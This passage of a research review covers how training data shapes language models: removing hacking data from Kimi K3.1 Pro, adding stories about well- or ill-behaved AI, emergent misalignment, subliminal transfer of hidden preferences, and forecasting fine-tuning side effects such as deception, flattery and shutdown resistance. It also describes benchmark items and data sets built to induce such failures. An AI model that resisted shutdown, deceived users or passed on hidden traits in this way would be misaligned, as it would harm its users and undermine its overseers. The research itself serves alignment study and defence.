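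Removing the material lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, and the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over K3. The failure rate, however, doubled from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might have shown a bigger difference, because this one counted a task as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate on single attempts would be about 54% with the material and 43% without it.

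Maier adds that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but rewarding a model for solving security tasks comes close to that, so the ability was at best partly unrequested. The version without those tasks is a better example of an unrequested ability, since its 81% came with general coding data and whatever hacking material remained from earlier training.

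This also weakens The Decoder's explanation for K3. K3.1 Pro had a shortage of hacking material in its later training too, but it did not stay near K3's level.

### Why the fact disappeared and the skill survived

These results may mean that facts depend on the documents that state them, whereas skills can come from other documents. A model that never reads that Dante was born in Florence has little chance of working it out, because nothing else about him implies it. But much of what a model needs to exploit a software flaw is also useful for writing and repairing ordinary programs, so a model could learn it from the general coding data that Moonshot kept. The mathematical answers that Ruis and colleagues studied likewise drew on documents that demonstrated a method.

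However, the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter, and the tests may explain much of the contrast. O'Brien and colleagues found that models performed at chance when they had to answer from memory. Moonshot gave its model the program's source code and a short hint. That makes its test more like the one with abstracts in the prompt, on which the filtered biology models also did well. If Moonshot had asked K3.1 Pro to recall facts about well-known attacks without reference material, the removal might have mattered much more.

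Moonshot may also have removed less than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered the text from the start of pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", so K3's original pretraining apparently stayed the same, including any hacking material in it. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed the data from "the training corpus", which sounds broader, but Maier mentions only midtraining and reinforcement learning. Hacking is also harder to filter with keywords than biology, because a programming exercise can teach a model to spot a dangerous error without mentioning security.

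Size could also matter, because K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the biology models, and a more capable model may reconstruct more from indirect evidence. If so, even facts may become harder to remove. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, and expects that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve. A cleaner comparison would remove both kinds of text from the same corpus before pretraining, then test facts and skills with and without reference material.

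### Adding stories about AI

Tice and colleagues added documents instead, and they measured a propensity. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or disobey people, including science fiction and AI safety research. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might learn from this writing how such an assistant behaves, much as Berglund and colleagues' models answered in German after reading that a chatbot called Pangolin did so.

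To test this, the researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. The first model's data was ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the documents. For the third and fourth, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, and these made up about 1% of the total. The invented documents, which included news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and film plots, showed AI systems misbehaving in the third model's data and behaving well in the fourth's.

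The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misalignment score is how often a model chose the bad action when prompted to act as an AI assistant. The researchers based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions and withheld the other 1,503, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

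| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, withheld questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no such reasoning to draw on. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites a similar finding from Anthropic that examples explaining why a response is appropriate work better than examples that only give the response.

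The fourth model may have done well because the test resembled its training. For each of the 2,671 questions, its data had roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the good action. Misaligned answers fell just as steeply on the withheld questions, which is some evidence against this explanation. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and they cover many of the same dangers, so the fourth model may have learned little more than to prefer whichever option sounds more responsible. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker still. They raised the score by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the withheld ones.

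All four models then went through the same further training as chat assistants. On the matched questions, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25. Unexpectedly, the model whose training included documents about misbehaving AI ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model is exposed to a lot of it early on. Predictions about the finished chatbots based only on the invented documents would therefore have been correct for the good examples but not for the bad ones.

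The order of the data mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers added good examples only in an extra stage at the end, using about a tenth as many tokens, the score after chat training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. A count of such documents in the whole corpus would therefore be of little use for prediction without their position in training.

These scores measure which action a model picks in a written test. They don't show whether it could carry out the bad action, or what it would do as an agent with real tools, and models of this size are too weak to test that. With the good examples, average performance on seven general tests also fell modestly, by two to four percentage points, though some of this may be chance because there was only one run per model.

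### Choosing data to get a wanted structure

In the experiments above, researchers changed the data and looked for an effect. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead start with the internal structure they want a model to have and calculate which change in the data should produce it.

First they measure how sensitive each part of a trained model is to the data. They do this without retraining, by varying the weights of one component, such as an attention head, at random around their trained values. They record how the loss on each token changes along with the average loss. The results, which they call susceptibilities, form a table χ with a row for each component and a column for each kind of text. A small change in the mixture of text, dh, should then change the structure by dμ:

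dμ = χ · dh, and therefore dh = χ† · dμ

where χ† is the table's inverse, or the nearest thing to one if it has no exact inverse. Suppose that one extra unit of text with repeated names strengthens copying by 2 and bracket matching by 1, while one extra unit of computer code strengthens each by 1. To strengthen copying by 1 and leave bracket matching alone, a developer would add one unit of repeated names and take away one unit of code.

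Wang and Murfet identified the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads in a language model with 3 million parameters, then changed how much those tokens counted in training. Giving the tokens more weight made the induction heads form sooner, and giving them less delayed the heads or prevented them from forming.

Their other main experiment tested which of two rules a model learns. Small transformers had to classify sequences of brackets. One rule checks whether the brackets are properly nested, and the other only checks whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The sequence ")(" passes only the second check, but both rules fitted the training data perfectly, like the two rules for forming English questions.

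The theory predicts that training will favour the rule that lets the weights vary more without raising the loss. The local learning coefficient measures this freedom, and a lower coefficient means more of it. If two solutions have the same loss and their coefficients differ by Δ, then after n examples the odds favour the one with the lower coefficient by roughly n^Δ to 1. With a difference of 0.5 and 10,000 examples, that is 100 to 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for sequences that would raise the coefficient of the unwanted rule more than that of the wanted one, and found that these sequences almost satisfied one of the rules. When they changed how common such sequences were and trained new models, the share of models that learned each rule shifted.

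The method has worked only on very small models and on structures that researchers already understood. The theory also assumes that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour, which has some support but no proof. In the bracket experiment, the new data changed the odds but did not guarantee the result. Some structures may not respond to any change in the available text. The calculation also requires measurements from inside a trained model, so it cannot make forecasts from the corpus alone. A developer who wanted to use the method to make a commercial model less deceptive would first have to find the structure that produces the deception.

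## Forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning from the data set

Developers usually fine-tune a model to change one thing, but sometimes something else changes too. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a data set about business skills and learned only after releasing the model that this data had made it more dishonest.

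Fine-tuning needs far less computation than pretraining, so researchers can check hundreds of forecasts made from data sets, each against a trained model. Most of these forecasts concern propensities. For example, a model that gives dangerous medical advice after fine-tuning could probably have given the same advice before, but was less likely to.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on code with security flaws, and the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of such code, a program that should accept only a company's own web addresses but checks them so loosely that an attacker could get past it by registering a similar address.

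*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. A forecaster who counted security flaws would have made the same prediction for both data sets and been wrong about one.

The usual explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, or personas, from its pretraining text. Flawed code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it makes the malicious character more likely in other conversations too. If the code is for a security course, it fits a well-meaning teacher just as well. A model infers the author of a text in a similar way. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may make the model worse at keeping its characters distinct.

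Experiments on the internals of models support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the effect is so broad because the optimizer can reach general misbehaviour more easily than misbehaviour in only one subject.

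Li and colleagues object that this account leaves out how much depends on the training data. They predicted which questions would bring out the misalignment, using the original model:

1. Run the original model on the training prompts and average its activations.
2. Run it on each of 822 test prompts and measure how far the activations are from that average.
3. Fine-tune the model, collect its answers to the test prompts, and have another model rate how harmful they are.

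*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These correlations are for groups of up to 20 prompts, measured at whichever layer worked best, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. Models that the researchers only told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The paper also reports that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

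The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short programs and flawed code as advice. The content stayed the same, but misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Fine-tuning could strengthen a character that the model already had, while a question's similarity to the training data affects how strongly that character shows. The accounts conflict over whether different data sets strengthen the same thing. In one model, Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between the misalignment directions produced by flawed code and by bad medical advice. Removing the flawed-code direction from the version trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

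### Subliminal learning

In the second surprise, the training data contain nothing that a reader could recognise as a cause. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 with an experiment like this:

1. Tell a model that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and discard any output that mentions cats.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
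4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student now names cats more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the best current explanation. Telling the teacher that it loves cats shifts its activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They calculated this shift as

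v = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction

The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it produces. The student can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, and then it talks about cats too. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it was generating numbers, nearly all the effect on the student disappeared. When they added v to a model that had no instruction about cats, its numbers still passed on the preference. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a few positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different tokens. The same paper notes that these experiments cannot show whether a student has acquired the preference or only a tendency to mention the animal.

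Blank and colleagues could partly predict which preferences would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they added the corresponding shift to the original model and measured how often it then named that animal. This rate correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained student named it. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and students did not learn those preferences. Peacocks were an exception at first, as students had not learned that preference after two passes through the data, but they had after ten.

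However, the researchers knew which animals to test, and someone who had only the numbers would have no reason to ask about peacocks. A more serious problem is that the effect usually disappears when the teacher and student are different models. The same numbers can change one model's answers but not another's, so a forecast from the numbers alone cannot be right about both.

In work by Draganov and colleagues, cited in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), preferences also passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions. Subliminal learning may also depend on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests. Blank and colleagues likewise found the effect only with LoRA.

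### Forecasting sixteen kinds of failure

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well these side effects can be predicted in general. Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, covers 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 failure modes, including flattery, deception and resistance to being shut down. It has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set makes a given failure more common.

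Each data set had about 1,000 examples. Ten of the data sets contained examples of one failure in one subject, such as flattery in business advice. Six contained correct answers to ordinary questions. The other sixteen came from two public fine-tuning collections, usually with bad examples making up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

To measure a failure, the researchers wrote 200 multiple-choice questions with one bad answer each. In one, a user suggests putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer praises the idea. Each model answered every question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged only if its increase met two conditions:

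- It was statistically significant across the 200 questions.
- It was larger than μ + K · σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the changes after fine-tuning the same model on the six harmless data sets.

They chose K separately for each model, so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would meet the condition. For example, if harmless training raises a model's rate of bad answers by 0.3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and K is 3, the rate must rise by more than 0.9 points to count as a failure. Without this condition, an increase of half a point could count.

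The forecasting system uses four signals, all available before the fine-tuning run:

- **Base rate (r):** how often this failure emerged in the runs used to build the system.
- **Push towards this failure (c):** how consistently the data encourage it. GPT-5 samples 100–200 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gives a score from 0 to 100.
- **Push towards any failure (m):** the highest of those scores across all the failures.
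- **Starting rate (b):** how often the model already chooses the bad answers.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = −1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40m − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. If all four are average, p is 12%. If c and m are both one standard deviation higher, p is 48%, and if r is also one higher, p is 71%. The scores c and m rise together so closely that the regression cannot separate them well, so the negative weight on c doesn't mean that encouraging a failure prevents it. Leaving c out did not make the forecasts worse.

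### How good the forecasts were

Chen and colleagues used two main scores. AUROC here is how often a forecaster ranks a case where the failure emerged above one where it did not. The Brier score also checks the probabilities themselves:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 70% and 30% to two cases where the failure emerged, and 40% and 10% to two where it did not. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The Brier score is (0.09 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01)/4, or about 0.19. Halving every probability would leave the AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to about 0.30.

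The test used the five most capable models and nine data sets, none of which were used to fit the regression. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 cases.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Regression with all four signals | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 |
| Leading models, given results from weaker models fine-tuned on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| Regression without the two scores from reading the data | 0.736 |
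| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Leading models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| The target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

The regression's Brier score was 0.134. The failure emerged in 22% of the cases, and predicting that probability every time would score 0.173. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were poor, and it scored 0.206 even with the four signals. The low score for self-forecasting may have little to do with introspection, because the target models were also weaker than the other forecasters.

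Reading the data helped most in comparing data sets. The base rate alone had an AUROC of 0.713, but the base rate for any one failure is the same for every data set, so it cannot show which data set is riskier. When the researchers compared data sets for one failure at a time, reading the data raised the AUROC from 0.70 to about 0.80, but it added nothing when they compared cases within a single data set. The system therefore mainly estimates how hazardous a data set is and adjusts little for the model that will train on it. That would be a serious weakness with data like the cat-lover's numbers.

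The forecasts may also have been easier than they would be in practice. For the ten data sets that targeted a failure, GPT-5 had confirmed that every example contained an identifiable instance of it, and the system then used GPT-5 to read the data. A developer worried about an unplanned side effect cannot assume that the data contains identifiable examples of it.

Choosing a bad answer in a test also differs from behaving badly in a conversation. Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove 24% of the examples from UltraChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. Four models chose fewer bad answers when fine-tuned on the remaining examples than on the full set, but for one of them, GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random worked better. The researchers then had another model hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1, and rated how concerning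 those versions' behaviour was on a scale of 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised the rating by 0.13 with the full data and 0.09 with the filtered data, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so it is unclear whether filtering helps in open conversation.

### Adding the data to the model's activations

GPT-5 can only report what it notices in the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to detect side effects that no reader would notice, a task they call Data2Behavior. They run the original model on the training examples, average its activations at the last token of each example, and add a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

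a′ = a + s · h

Here a is the activation at some layer, h is the average over the training examples at that layer, and s sets the strength. The weights don't change. The method took about 450 seconds for one model, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning it.

The researchers tested it on data that secretly encouraged a preference, such as liking pandas more than other animals. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the preferred item.

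| Preferred item | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | Observed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The prediction for Reagan got the direction right but missed the size of the change, which was enormous, and the prediction for New York was completely wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also cut the rate for New York to 0.8%, so fine-tuning in general probably caused most of the fall.

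The choice of s is a further problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which in their safety tests meant the highest prediction, even when a lower one was closer to what happened. If they chose the same way for preferences, the method could hardly have predicted the fall for New York, because the values they tried include 0, at which the model answers as it did before. The choice matters a great deal, since in one test with Reagan the predicted rate was 17.6% when s was 2 and zero when it was 3.

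The method also predicted that training on insecure code would raise the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 44.9%, and the observed rate was 45.4%. But training on secure code raised the rate to 47.9%, so in this test the increase had little to do with security flaws.

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025, use activations in a more targeted way. To find a direction for evil, the researchers run a model with an instruction to be evil and again with one to be kind, then subtract the average activations of the kind runs from those of the evil runs. The same procedure works for other traits. As *Knowingly Wrong* describes, they found that models which moved further along such a direction during fine-tuning showed the trait more strongly afterwards. They also proposed flagging suspicious data sets before fine-tuning by measuring how far the training examples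 point along the direction. In one surprising case, training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more prone to evil answers.

This is more selective than adding the whole average, because the forecaster measures only one trait in the data. But someone has to name that trait first.

### What the preferred answers have in common

Many developers also train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the answers in each pair using the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. They grouped related features and calculated which groups were more common in the preferred answers. If refusal features appeared in 30% of preferred answers and 45% of rejected ones, for example, the researchers would predict that training makes the model refuse less often.

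They tested this on Dolci, a public data set, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. When they looked for differences across the whole data set, their predictions had an R² of 0.9 with the changes they measured after training. When they looked for changes that depended on the kind of prompt, R² was 0.58. Some kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were small and harder to measure.

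The method found problems that nobody had put in the data on purpose. Some of Dolci's preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and after training on the pairs, the model did worse on standard safety tests. The model also flattered users more when they asked about speculative physics, and added more web links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

The high R² needs some caution because Bhalla and colleagues used the same features to predict the changes and to measure them, and took the test prompts from Dolci. Their predictions might be less accurate on very different prompts. But their method did not start from a list of failures, so of these methods it comes closest to finding a side effect that no one has thought of.

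### Data sets built to be surprising

Researchers have tested most methods on only a few surprising data sets, because they had to make each one by hand or find it by accident. Ye and colleagues automated the search. In one of their methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible data sets, and the program keeps and modifies the descriptions whose data sets cause a chosen behaviour but look ordinary and give little warning of it. Together, their methods produced 6,575 data sets of about 150 examples each, covering eight behaviours such as threatening the user and answering as if living in the nineteenth century.

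Ye and colleagues showed some of these data sets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guessing did so well because many data sets caused several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. However, when it missed a data set's intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the data sets also caused. When only the intended behaviour counted, the model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and guessing 12.5%.

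This looks much better than the near-chance results for leading models in *Alignment Forecasting*, but the questions there were harder. Chen and colleagues asked whether a particular failure would increase by more than an unstated threshold. Here the model was told that at least one of eight behaviours would appear, so it only had to pick the most likely, which is easier than judging whether there will be an effect at all.

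The side effects of a data set also depend partly on the model. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights for the search, then fine-tuned five others on the same data. For 72% of the data sets, the behaviour became more common in all five. The share was 84% for data sets whose effects all three AI judges had predicted, and 53% for those whose effects none of the judges had predicted. A forecaster who reads only the data can therefore expect to be right about many models, but less often when the effect is hard to predict, which is when a warning would be most valuable. Some data sets did not have the same effect even when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on the same model.

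### From fine-tuning to pretraining

The methods differ in what a forecaster needs before starting.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The data, the model's answers to test questions, and results from earlier fine-tuning runs | The probability that a named failure emerges |
| Li and colleagues | The data, test prompts and the model's activations | Which prompts will get the most harmful answers |
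| Wang and colleagues | The data, test questions and the model's activations | How common a named behaviour will be |
| Persona vectors | The data, a named trait and the model's activations | Whether the data encourage that trait |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Pairs of answers, the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder | Which features of its answers will change |

All of these methods use an existing model, so none forecasts from the corpus alone. Only the first works for models whose activations are secret. Forecasting competence after fine-tuning may be easier, at least with a short trial run. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) combined such a run with simple descriptions of the data. Across 370 fine-tuning runs, 95.1% of its predictions were within three percentage points of the model's actual test score.

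For pretraining there is no existing model to measure, so a developer could use an earlier model or the first checkpoints of the new one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some reason to think this could work, because persona directions taken from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model. The developer could then measure the remaining text along those directions before training on it.

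The approach of Chen and colleagues would be harder to transfer to pretraining. They fitted their regression to the results of 154 fine-tuning runs. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* took 20,000 processor-hours, so 154 pretraining runs of that size would take about 3 million. A sample of 200 examples also covers a fifth of a 1,000-example data set, but almost none of a corpus with trillions of tokens.

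Documents may also affect a model differently from questions and answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Pretraining text consists mostly of documents, so a method fitted to questions and answers could raise many false alarms. It could also miss delayed effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training on documents can link two behaviours so that one stays mostly hidden until later fine-tuning on the other brings it out. A developer who tested the model between the two stages might miss the hidden behaviour.

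Failures that nobody has named are even harder to forecast. Chen and colleagues suggest using their score for how strongly a data set pushes a model towards any failure as a general warning, because it correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. They propose testing this by leaving some failures out when they build the system and checking whether it still flags the data that cause them. A developer could then hold back a data set without knowing exactly what it would do. But the score comes from a language model reading the examples, so it would miss a trait passed on through data that show no sign of it, such as a love of cats passed on through lists of numbers that a teacher model generated.
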